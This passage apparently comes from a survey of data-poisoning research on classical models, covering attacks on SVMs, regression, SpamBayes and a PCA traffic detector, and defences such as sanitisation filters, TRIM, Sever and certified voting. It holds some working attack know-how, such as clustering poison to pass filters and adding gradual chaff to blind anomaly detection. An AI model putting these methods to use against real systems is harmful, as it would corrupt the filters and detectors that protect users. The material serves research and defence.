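Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the furthest the attacker can shift the boundary.

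With class centres at −2 and 2 and σ = 1, the clean classifier f(x) = x has an error of 2.28% and an average hinge loss of 0.08. The reversed classifier f(x) = −x has an error of 97.7% and an average loss of 3.00 on the same clean data. Each poisoned point at the edge has a loss of 1 + u under the first classifier and zero under the second. If the poisoning ratio is 3% and the poison is split equally between the two ends, training switches to the reversed classifier once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, the difference between the two clean losses. This happens when u reaches about 96.

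Below that value, the attacker does best by putting all her points at one end. This moves the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error to only 2.36%. If the centres are closer together, at −1 and 1, a range of about 53 is enough for the flip.

The error of a real SVM doesn't jump like this because its weights can shrink gradually. When Suya and colleagues let the weight take any value and placed all the poison at u with the label −1, the weight fell as u grew, and the error climbed steadily. Smaller weights bring the scores of the two classes closer together, so a slight shift in the offset misclassifies more points. The poison did more damage when the classes were poorly separated.

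### A bound for other data

For data of any shape, the paper gives an upper limit. It takes the minimax bound of Steinhardt and colleagues and evaluates it at the clean classifier. With the hinge loss, if $L_c$ is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, it becomes

$$\text{error after poisoning}\le L_c+\varepsilon\,(1+\text{projected size}).$$

The last term is the most that the poisoned points can add to the clean classifier's loss, provided that classifier's boundary passes through the feasible set. Well-separated classes with little spread make $L_c$ small, and a small feasible set makes the last term small. If $L_c$ is 0.05 and the ratio is 0.03, a projected size of 4 gives 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.20, so no attack can push the error above 20%. A size of 40 gives 1.28, which doesn't limit the error because it is above 100%.

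Evaluating the bound at a better-chosen classifier gives limits of 20.1% for MNIST 1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Suya and colleagues suspect that much of the gap exists because the bound is loose, since the hinge loss overstates the number of mistakes. Still, nobody has used this bound to show that MNIST 1-7 is safe at a 3% poisoning ratio without a filter.

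Some of the gap may also come from weak attacks. The paper proves that, against an undefended classifier, the best attack never does less damage with a larger budget. On Enron, several attacks did less damage at higher ratios, so they can't have been optimal there.

### Changing the factors deliberately

A comparison of seven datasets can only show that the ratios and the damage are correlated. The datasets are also not all independent, since three come from MNIST and two from Enron. The experiments that change a dataset's properties are therefore more informative.

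The cleanest experiment changes only the feasible set. On MNIST 1-7, Suya and colleagues raised the highest pixel value allowed in poisoned images from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and left the clean images unchanged. The increase in error from poisoning grew from 2.4 points to 3.6, 4.9, 7.8, 9.8 and 15.6. An image with a pixel value of 10 isn't valid, but the experiment is good evidence that a larger feasible set lets the attacker do more damage.

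Shrinking the feasible set with a data filter should therefore help. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the separation-to-size ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. The attacks increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without them. This improvement was predicted, but it is disappointingly small. Filtered Enron still lost about four times as much accuracy as MNIST 4-9, which has nearly the same separation-to-size ratio. This may be because Enron's separation-to-spread ratio stayed at 1.18. On MNIST 1-7 at a poisoning ratio of 10%, the same kind of filter reduced the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0.

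The other two factors are harder to isolate. In one test, Suya and colleagues replaced digits far from the boundary with repeated copies of digits close to it. The increase in error from poisoning grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points as the separation-to-spread ratio fell from 6.25 to 4.55. However, the clean classifier also changed, and the separation-to-size ratio fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so either ratio could be responsible.

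They also tried to make a dataset harder to poison by using better features. They passed photographs of trucks and ships through neural networks of varying quality and trained linear classifiers on the outputs. Better networks raised both ratios and reduced the damage, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error.

The training data for those networks already included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed these two classes from that data, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for the ratio of separation to spread and −0.90 for the ratio of separation to size. Both figures come from a small number of networks. The approach also needs an unpoisoned feature extractor.

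The ratios are less useful for comparing different kinds of learner. A simple neural network on MNIST had lower ratios than a deeper one on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, so it should have been easier to poison. But published attacks raised its error by 9.6 points, compared with 13.7 for the deeper network. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they say the ratios can't predict how much the error will rise.

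### Steering training towards a chosen classifier

Another way to measure resistance is to pick a bad classifier and count how many poisoned points it takes to produce it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, designed the model-targeted attack to do this. The attacker knows the training data and first prepares a target classifier, for instance by training on data with flipped labels. She then repeats three steps:

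1. Train on the clean data plus the poisoned points so far.
2. Find the feasible point whose loss under the current classifier most exceeds its loss under the target.
3. Add that point to the training data.

Each added point fits the target classifier but not the current one, so training on it tends to move the current classifier towards the target. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, the paper proves that the largest difference in loss between the two classifiers shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T after T added points, as long as some training set could produce the target.

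The same reasoning gives a minimum number of poisoned points. Training won't produce the target classifier while another classifier has a lower total loss. In the four-point example, let the target be the reversed classifier f(x) = −x. Its total hinge loss on the clean data is 10, while the clean classifier f(x) = x has a loss of zero. Their weights are the same size, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison. If inputs can go up to 5, each poisoned point can reduce the difference in loss by at most 6, so the attacker needs at least two. If inputs can only go up to 2, each point can reduce it by at most 3, so the attacker needs at least four.

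The table shows what the attack needed against linear SVMs. The retrained SVMs came within two percentage points of the intended error.

| Dataset | Intended error | Points added (ratio) | Calculated minimum (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | 5% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 (7%) |
| MNIST 1-7 | 10% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 (30%) |
| MNIST 1-7 | 15% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 (38%) |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
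| Dogfish | 20% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

The contrast between the two datasets agrees with the 2023 comparison. However, the minimum applies only to the classifier that the attack produced, and another classifier that makes as many mistakes may take fewer poisoned points to reach. This clearly happened with MNIST 1-7, where a poisoning ratio of 10% was enough for an error of 8.9% in the 2023 tests, which used better-chosen targets.

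Even when a dataset resists a general loss of accuracy, poisoning can sharply reduce accuracy on one group. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues targeted a cluster of low-income people in the Adult dataset, all of whom an SVM trained on clean data classified correctly. With a poisoning ratio of about 12%, the SVM's accuracy on that cluster fell to 0.5%.

### When a target is out of reach

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) calculates how much poisoned data an attacker needs to reach target weights w, even if the attacker can use any input. Training can stop at w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned points cancel there. The paper examines these gradients along the direction of w.

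For an SVM without a penalty, a point that violates the margin contributes −y f(x) in that direction. This can be as large as the attacker likes but never less than −1. A bad classifier gives many clean points a score on the wrong side, so their average contribution, A, is positive. Poison at a ratio ε can cancel at most ε of it. The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon\ge A.$$

If A is negative, any poisoning ratio is enough. Logistic regression has a similar threshold, about 3.6 times its own value of A. Least-squares regression has no threshold if the attacker can choose the response value freely, so a tiny amount of poison can produce any target if the poison lies far enough away. The freedom to choose the response also matters for LASSO and its relatives. If labels are restricted to −1 and +1, a point's contribution can't fall below −1/4, and the same argument gives least squares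 a threshold of 4A.

These thresholds limit which classifiers an attacker can produce, but not necessarily how much damage the attacker can do. In the earlier four-point example, with no offset and no penalty, the clean points contribute 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the target f(x) = −x, so A is 1.5 and the attacker needs six poisoned points for the four clean ones. The target f(x) = −x/7 makes the same four mistakes, but A is only 0.21, and the attacker can produce this classifier with a single poisoned point at (7, −1).

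Lu and colleagues saw the same effect with logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. Their attack, called gradient canceling, adjusts the poisoned inputs until the total gradient at the target is as close to zero as possible. One target would have cut accuracy by 71 percentage points, but its threshold ratio was 115%. At a ratio of 3%, the attack still cut accuracy by 23 points. Lu and colleagues then halved the target's weights, which left its predictions unchanged, and the attack cut accuracy by 44 points at the same ratio.

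When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned pixels to the range found in the clean data, the drop in accuracy shrank from 23 points to 11, so about half of it had depended on pixel values outside that range. This agrees with the finding that the size of the feasible set matters. The 11-point drop was still much larger than the 2.8 points from the best attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. They had conceded there that a small share of poison would ideally reduce accuracy far more than theirs did. An improvement this large within a year is a reason not to treat a dataset as resistant just because current attacks fail on it.

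Vulnerability also varies within a dataset. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use measurements of the clean model to identify the test inputs whose predictions targeted attacks can change most and least easily. They argue that an average success rate over randomly chosen targets hides these differences. Their work concerns single predictions, so it doesn't test the explanation for whole datasets. However, Suya and colleagues expected their three factors to matter for targeted attacks too, along with the chosen input's position relative to the rest of the data and the clean model's decision boundary.

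## Defences tested against attackers who know them

Defenders can rarely choose a dataset that resists poisoning, but they can always try to remove suspicious points before training. Koh and colleagues tested whether this data sanitisation works against an attacker who plans for it. They poisoned linear SVMs at ratios of up to 3% and considered only automatic filters, since many datasets are too large for people to inspect.

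Each of the five filters scores every training point by how unusual it looks, and the defender discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

| Filter | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre (L2) | how far the point lies from the average of its class |
| Slab | the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | the point's hinge loss under an SVM trained on all the data |
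| SVD | how much of the point lies outside the main directions of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | the distance to the fifth-nearest point |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the data. Koh and colleagues kept enough of them to capture 95% of the sum of squared feature values. The defender has to compute all these scores from the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

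### Points that vouch for each other

The nearest-neighbour filter accepts any point that is close to other points. Enron has 4,137 training emails, so a ratio of 3% lets the attacker add 124 poisoned points. If she adds 62 copies of each of two points, every copy has 61 neighbours at a distance of zero. The filter may instead discard a genuine email whose unusual vocabulary leaves it without close neighbours.

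Clustering also weakens the SVD and loss filters. A tight cluster far from the other data can contribute so much in its own direction that this becomes one of the data's main directions. Misfitting 62 copies of a point also adds 62 times as much to the SVM's training loss as misfitting a single copy. Training therefore tends to fit the cluster, which leaves its points with a low loss.

The attacker gives up very little by crowding her points together. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one in each class, can produce any SVM that a more scattered attack could produce, as long as the feasible set for each class is convex. The reason is easiest to see for points that violate the margin. Such a point pulls on the weights in proportion to $yx$, so ten of them with the same label pull exactly as hard as ten copies of their average. The average also violates the margin, and it lies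 in the feasible set because that set is convex. (The theorem allows fractional copies, which real attacks have to round.)

A defender could discard exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

### Room inside the threshold

The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade with clusters, because 3% poison barely moves the class centres, but they leave room for poisoned points elsewhere. If each of d features varies independently around the class centre with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point is about $\sqrt d$ from the centre but only about 1 away in any particular direction. The L2 filter has to accept distances of around $\sqrt d$, so a poisoned point can be that far away in a single direction. With Enron's 5,116 word counts, $\sqrt d$ is about 72. Real word counts are neither independent nor equally variable, so this is only a rough picture,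 but it shows why the filter leaves more room as the number of features grows.

The slab filter blocks extreme values along one line and leaves every direction at right angles to it open.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem. Even a perfect detector, which accepted only points that could plausibly have come from the clean data, would let the attacker choose which plausible points to add. She could choose them all from the same side of the distribution. Each would look normal on its own, but together they would shift the averages that training depends on.

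### Three ways to find harmful points

The attacker still has to find the most harmful points that the filters let through. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks, called influence, KKT and min-max.

**The influence attack** follows the gradient of the test loss, like the 2012 attack on SVMs, and moves each point back to the nearest feasible position after every step. It optimises only two locations instead of 124 separate emails. The gradient formula uses the second derivative of the hinge loss, which is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces the hinge loss with a smooth approximation during the search.

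**The KKT attack** avoids the bilevel problem by choosing the bad classifier in advance. Koh and colleagues call this classifier's weights the decoy parameters. To get them, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of some test examples to the clean data and trains on the result. This classifier does badly on the test set but fits the clean training data fairly well. It needs to, because a small amount of poison can't make training produce a classifier that fits the clean data very poorly.

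She then looks for points that make training stop at the decoy θ. Training stops where all the pulls on the weights cancel, so for an SVM she minimises

$$\big\|\,g-\epsilon_+x_++\epsilon_-x_-+\lambda\theta\,\big\|^2 .$$

Here g is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the two poisoned inputs, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are their shares of the budget. Since θ is fixed, this is a convex problem for any split of the budget, and standard software solves it quickly. The attacker can try many decoys and several splits and keep the best. On Enron, Koh and colleagues generated 99 decoys, dropped those clearly worse than another, and attacked with the remaining 48.

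The decoy also helps the attacker evade the loss filter. That filter depends on the trained model, which she can't know until the attack is finished. But if the attack works, the model will be close to the decoy, so she requires her points to have a low loss under the decoy.

**The min-max attack** improves on the attack published with Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate. The earlier attack repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model. When the poisoning budget is small, the trained model may not fit these points. They then have little effect on its performance on clean data, and their loss stays high, so the loss filter removes them. The improved attack adds points that have a high loss under the current model but a low loss under a decoy model. Fitting these points pulls the trained model towards the decoy.

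Word counts in emails must be whole numbers, so the attacker can round a count of 0.5 to 0 or 1 at random. This preserves the average but doubles the expected square from 0.25 to 0.5. Over thousands of words, rounding can push an email past the L2 threshold. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding and repeat each rounded email two or three times so that the poison stays clustered.

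### How much damage got through

The table shows the SVM's test error with 3% poison. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against each attack, and the figures come from whichever filter worked best.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
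| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The error rose less on image datasets. The influence attack raised it from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly affected the SVM that separates 1s from 7s. On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

Older attacks raised the error much less against the same filters. A gradient attack without the clustering, smoothing and rounding improvements could not push the error on Enron above 10%, and the earlier min-max attack reached 10.0% even with better rounding. Koh and colleagues call these attacks ineffective, though 10% is still more than three times the clean error.

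Some filters also helped more than others. Koh and colleagues consider the L2 filter essential, because without it a poisoned point can lie arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The influence attack would have worked just as well without the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters. Suya and colleagues' later test on Enron, in which the L2 and slab filters together reduced the error by only about six percentage points, is consistent with these results.

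The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, and she used the test set to choose her step size and decoys. Some of her emails would have looked like nonsense to a human reader. The figures show the damage a filter may have to withstand, but a less informed attacker might do less.

They also show that testing a defence only against an attack that ignores it can be misleading, because the result mostly measures the weakness of the attack. A defender who tried the loss filter only against the older min-max attack would have measured a 10% error, but an attack designed against that filter could more than double it. Koh and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it.

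### Correcting labels instead of removing points

Label sanitisation keeps every training input but corrects suspicious labels. In a common version, the defender gives each point the most common label among its nearest neighbours if enough of them share it.

This works well against careless labelling. Suppose all the inputs in some region should have the same label and 20% of the labels there are flipped at random. Among five neighbours, the wrong label has a majority only about 6% of the time. But if an attacker flips most of the labels in one small region, the defender will change the remaining correct labels to match. Like the nearest-neighbour filter, the method wrongly assumes that labels which agree with their neighbours are honest. It can also change correct labels near the boundary between the classes, where neighbours often belong to different ones.

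### TRIM: fit, discard, refit

Regression allows a different kind of defence, because a poisoned point that pulls the line away from the clean data should end up with a large residual once the line is right. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called TRIM. It works with ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. Given N training points, of which n are clean, the defender does the following:

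1. Fit the regression to n points chosen at random.
2. Calculate the residuals of all N points.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

TRIM is a search for the smallest loss that any line can achieve on any n of the N points:

$$\min_{\theta,\ I}\ \mathcal L(D_I,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I|=n .$$

Each round of TRIM either lowers the loss or ends the search. Since the training data has only finitely many subsets, TRIM must eventually stop, and in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

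Their guarantee concerns the best possible solution $\hat\theta$. Let α be the ratio of poisoned to clean points and L the loss of the regression trained on clean data alone. Then there are at least (1 − α)n clean points on which the mean squared error of $\hat\theta$ is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\alpha}.$$

The theorem holds because the n clean points are one of the subsets TRIM could have chosen, so the total loss on the subset it does choose can't exceed nL. At most αn of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and their average squared error is at most L/(1 − α), or 1.25L when α = 20%. The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker picks her points, but it doesn't cover the clean points that TRIM discards. For LASSO, L also includes the penalty, which makes the limit looser.

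A bigger gap is that TRIM may not find the best solution. For example, suppose the data are the four clean points from the earlier least-squares example and the poisoned point (5, −1), so n is 4 and N is 5. If the random start leaves out the poisoned point, TRIM fits the correct line, 0.6x, with a total squared error of 0.4. If it leaves out the genuine point at x = 1, the fit is 0.067x − 0.567. That genuine point has a residual of 1.5 under this line, while the poisoned point's is only 0.77. TRIM therefore keeps the poisoned point and stops, with a total squared error of 2.87, and the line misclassifies both positive inputs. The guarantee does not cover this outcome. A defender can reduce the risk by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss.

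### How TRIM did in tests

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third for training, and averaged results over five runs at poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. Their strongest attacks built on the gradient attack that Xiao and colleagues designed for LASSO. In regression the attacker can choose any response value in the allowed range, so these attacks usually optimised the response along with the features.

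With 20% poison in the house-price data, LASSO's mean squared error was 0.054 under the older attack and 0.369 under the new one. Prices ran from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.369 means a typical miss of about 61% of the price range. With the same amount of poison in the warfarin data, LASSO's predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients.

With TRIM, the errors of LASSO and ridge regression stayed within 1% of their values without poison. For LASSO on house prices, the error was even 6% lower than without poison, perhaps because TRIM also dropped some unusual genuine houses. The defences they compared it with did much worse. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60, and other defences had these effects:

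- **Huber regression**, which penalises large residuals in proportion to their size instead of their square, made the error 3.3 times worse than no defence.
- **RANSAC**, which fits many random samples and looks for one that most points agree with, reduced the error to 4.7 times its unpoisoned value.
- **RONI** (reject on negative impact), which discards a point if adding it makes a model noticeably worse, increased the error by another 18%. It tests points singly, and each poisoned point had only a small effect.

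These results are impressive, but the attacks were not designed to get past TRIM. By the standard Koh and colleagues set in the same year, this tests TRIM against an attacker who ignores the defence. Jagielski and colleagues also gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points.

### What later work found

A real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the warfarin, loan and house data at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. If the guess was too low, some poison remained. If it was too high, TRIM discarded useful clean data and the error rose again. Their version, iTrim, searches for the right rate by running TRIM repeatedly. They report that it consistently did better than TRIM on 26 datasets.

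Müller and colleagues also introduced a simple attack called Flip. The attacker collects similar data of her own, picks the examples whose responses are closest to one end of the allowed range, and moves those responses to the other end. She doesn't need to know anything about the model. Adding 2% of such points to the warfarin data raised LASSO's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.20, and 22% fewer patients got a predicted dose close to the right one. The dataset came from 59 contributors, so 2% is roughly one contributor's share.

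Flip barely affected Huber regression, raising its error from 8.40 to 8.46. Against the optimised attack on house prices, however, Huber regression had made the results worse. The two tests used different datasets and attacks, so a defender could not judge from either result alone whether Huber regression is safe to use.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, report that the Nopt attack causes larger errors than Jagielski and colleagues' attack with the same share of poisoned points. Nopt maximises the loss on the clean and poisoned points together, which is an odd goal because an attacker gains nothing from errors on her own points. The older min-max attack on SVMs failed at small budgets partly for that reason.

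Wen and colleagues also argue that TRIM can take exponentially long. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially, but this only sets an upper limit on the number of rounds and doesn't show that any dataset comes near it. Their alternative, Proda, fits models to random groups of points and relies on some groups being free of poison. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a random group of 10 points is clean about 11% of the time, but a group of 100 is clean about once in five billion draws. Proda therefore depends on small groups, which is awkward for a regression with hundreds of features.

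They suggest that a defender who can't work out what share of the data is poisoned should assume 20% as a worst case. Müller and colleagues' results are evidence against this advice for TRIM, at least when the true share is much lower.

By 2026, regression researchers had begun to use the stricter test, in which the attacker knows the defence. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* makes avoiding detection part of the attacker's goal.

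### Removing points that pull together

TRIM selects points by the size of their residuals. *Sever* (2018), by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, instead uses the gradient of each point's loss, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, the point pulls the model. The defender trains a model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and discards the points whose gradients are most extreme along it. The defender then retrains and repeats the process until the gradients don't vary unusually in any direction.

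The method relies on the fact that the gradients on a trained model must cancel. Suppose 3% of the training points are poisoned, there is no penalty, and the model fits the clean points badly enough that their gradients average 0.3 in one direction. The poisoned gradients must then average 0.3 × 97/3 = 9.7 in the opposite direction. If there are 100 features and clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a typical clean gradient has a length of about 10, so a poisoned gradient need not be unusually long. Along the direction of the poisoned gradients, however, clean gradients rarely exceed 3, so an average of 9.7 stands out.

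The same reasoning suggests how much an attacker can still do. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and the poisoned share is ε, poisoned gradients of size g add about εg² to the variance along their common direction. To avoid standing out against a clean variance of σ², the attacker must keep g to around $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so her total pull is at most about

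$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\varepsilon}=\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon .$$

*Sever* proves that, with a probability of at least 90%, its method ends at a model where the average gradient on clean data is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance for inexact training. Every round except the last discards at least one point, so there are at most n rounds.

The limit's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the number of features. A filter that checks only the length of each gradient would have to accept lengths of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which would let the poison shift the average gradient by $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$. With 3% poison and 5,116 features, this is about 2.1σ, compared with 0.17σ for $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. The comparison ignores the constant, which could be large. A small average gradient also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, so a defender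 can't use the theorem to calculate how many emails will be misclassified.

Koh and colleagues thought the method was promising and seemed more robust than many traditional ones. They did not test it against their attacks but suggested doing so.

### Voting among separate models

Certified voting offers a guarantee for each prediction. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each point to a part based only on the point's contents, so inserting one point can't move any others. If training has no uncontrolled randomness, an inserted point affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

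Suppose 50 models classify an email and the vote is 38 to 12. After 12 insertions, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, so the classification doesn't change. A thirteenth could produce a tie. This holds whatever the inserted points contain and however much the attacker knows, and it doesn't require a filter. An attacker who edits existing points may change twice as many votes, because an edited point can move from one part of the training data to another, affecting two models. The classification is then guaranteed to stay the same for only six edits.

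The price is that each model learns from little data. Fifty parts of Enron would have about 83 emails each, described by 5,116 word counts, and 12 insertions would be a poisoning ratio of only 0.3%. To withstand a larger ratio, the defender needs more and smaller parts. Even a unanimous vote among k models survives fewer than k/2 insertions, so resisting a ratio of ε takes more than 2εn parts. Each part then has fewer than

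$$\frac{n}{2\varepsilon n}=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

clean examples on average, however large the whole dataset is. At a ratio of 3%, that is about 16 examples per model. At 0.1% it is 500, which is much more practical.

Results on handwritten digits give an idea of how much training on small parts would reduce accuracy on clean data. Linear SVMs trained on 100 images had error rates of 2% to 5% in the 2012 experiments, while Koh and colleagues' SVM for telling 1s from 7s had an error rate of 0.7% with 13,007 images. Voting would recover some of the difference, since the models don't all make the same mistakes. With 100 images per part, there would be 130 models, and inserting 64 images, about 0.5% of the training set, could not overturn a unanimous vote. On text, where most words are rare, models trained on small parts would probably lose more accuracy.

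Steinhardt and colleagues certified a far larger budget for the same two digits, with an error of at most 7% at 30% poison, but only for a filter that knows the true class centres. Gupta and colleagues (2025) and Costa and colleagues (2026) calculated guaranteed limits for linear classifiers without such a filter, the former for label changes and the latter for logistic regression, but these limits are mostly too loose to reassure a defender.

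## Evidence from deployed systems

The attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had trained for the experiment. Two projects at the University of California, Berkeley, tested poisoning under more realistic conditions. One poisoned SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and the other poisoned a detector of unusual network traffic, using measurements from a working backbone network. Neither system is an SVM or LASSO, so the error rates don't apply to those methods, but both projects limited attackers to the access an outsider might plausibly get.

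### A spam filter that trains on the attacker's mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on the mail its users receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose the headers, and the filter always learns her messages as spam. She doesn't need to choose a false label, as she could in the SVM attacks, because she fills her spam with words from ordinary mail, which the filter then learns to associate with spam.

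SpamBayes gives each word w a spam score based on how often it appears in each kind of message:

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of those messages that contain the word $w$. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value. Suppose the filter has 5,000 messages of each kind and the attacker adds 101 spam messages that each contain all three of the words below.

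| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 legitimate, 0 spam | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 legitimate, 1,000 spam | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Rare words are easy to corrupt, but Huang and colleagues point out that they are less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block. The attacker therefore includes as many words as she can.

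SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most informative words into a single score between 0 and 1. It treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between. An attacker doesn't need a bilevel search to poison the filter, because adding a word to her message doesn't change any other word's score and never weakens the attack.

Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists against the SpamBayes filter, using a public collection of spam and legitimate mail. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary of 98,568 words, because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would gain nothing from keeping it on.

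The attacker's share of 1% is misleading, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. The 204 messages they added from the Usenet list made up only 2% of the messages but contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. Each attack message was about as long as 300 ordinary ones, so even a crude limit on length would have stopped the attack. Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt to such a limit, but they didn't test this.

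A second attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words she guesses will be in that message. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such spam messages to 5,000 ordinary ones, a ratio of 6% (the paper prints 16%). An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of her targets. The researchers tested only 20 target messages, so the 60% figure is rough.

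The same paper introduced RONI, the defence that later made results worse in Jagielski and colleagues' regression tests. RONI trains SpamBayes on 20 messages, with and without the suspicious one, and compares the results on 50 others. On average over five trials, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught every dictionary message without discarding any ordinary spam.

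RONI worked here because each attack message did a lot of damage by itself. It failed against the attack on a single expected message, which may barely affect the other messages used in the test.

### A traffic detector that learns from gradual changes

The second project attacked a detector that internet providers could use to spot floods of traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It measures the traffic on every link of the network, treats the few strongest directions as normal variation, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them:

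$$\|(I-P)(y-\mu)\|^2>Q.$$

Here y lists the current traffic on each link, μ is the average, P projects onto the normal directions, and Q is the alarm threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds varying amounts of extra traffic there, known as chaff, while the detector is collecting its training data. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so one of its "normal" directions turns towards the attacker's route. If the angle between the route and the normal directions shrinks from 60° to 20°, the part of the flood that the detector counts as abnormal falls from 87% of the flood's size to 34%. If the threshold doesn't change, the attacker can then send a flood 2.5 times as large without setting off the alarm.

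Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested poisoning on traffic data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector missed 4% of floods when it trained on clean data. Raising average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and raising it by 10% increased the miss rate to 24%. The attacker added most of the extra traffic when the link was already busy, which required knowing its current load. Adding traffic at random was less effective.

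A slower version of the attack exploits weekly retraining. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) assumes that the operator removes any traffic the detector flags before training the next week's model. This step might remove a sudden burst of chaff (junk traffic added by the attacker). But if the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, each model learns to accept slightly more, and the next week's larger amount looks normal. With traffic growing by 5% a week, half of the attacker's floods went undetected after three weeks.

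With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector also performed little better at its ordinary task than one that raised alarms at random. However, the attacker must control a router or customers' machines where the traffic enters the network, and that access is harder to get than an email address.

ANTIDOTE also proposes a defence of the same name, which replaces the variance with a measure based on medians. Take the five readings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which have a variance of 2. If an attacker raises the last one to 20, the variance rises to about 68, but the median distance from the median stays at 1. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed almost as well as the original when there was no poisoning. The tests used chaff designed to mislead ordinary PCA, so they don't show how ANTIDOTE would cope with an attacker who targets medians.

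### Attempts to mistrain Gmail

Both Berkeley projects simulated their attacks on recorded data. In 2011, Huang and colleagues wrote that the known attacks on working spam filters tended to be evasion attacks.

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

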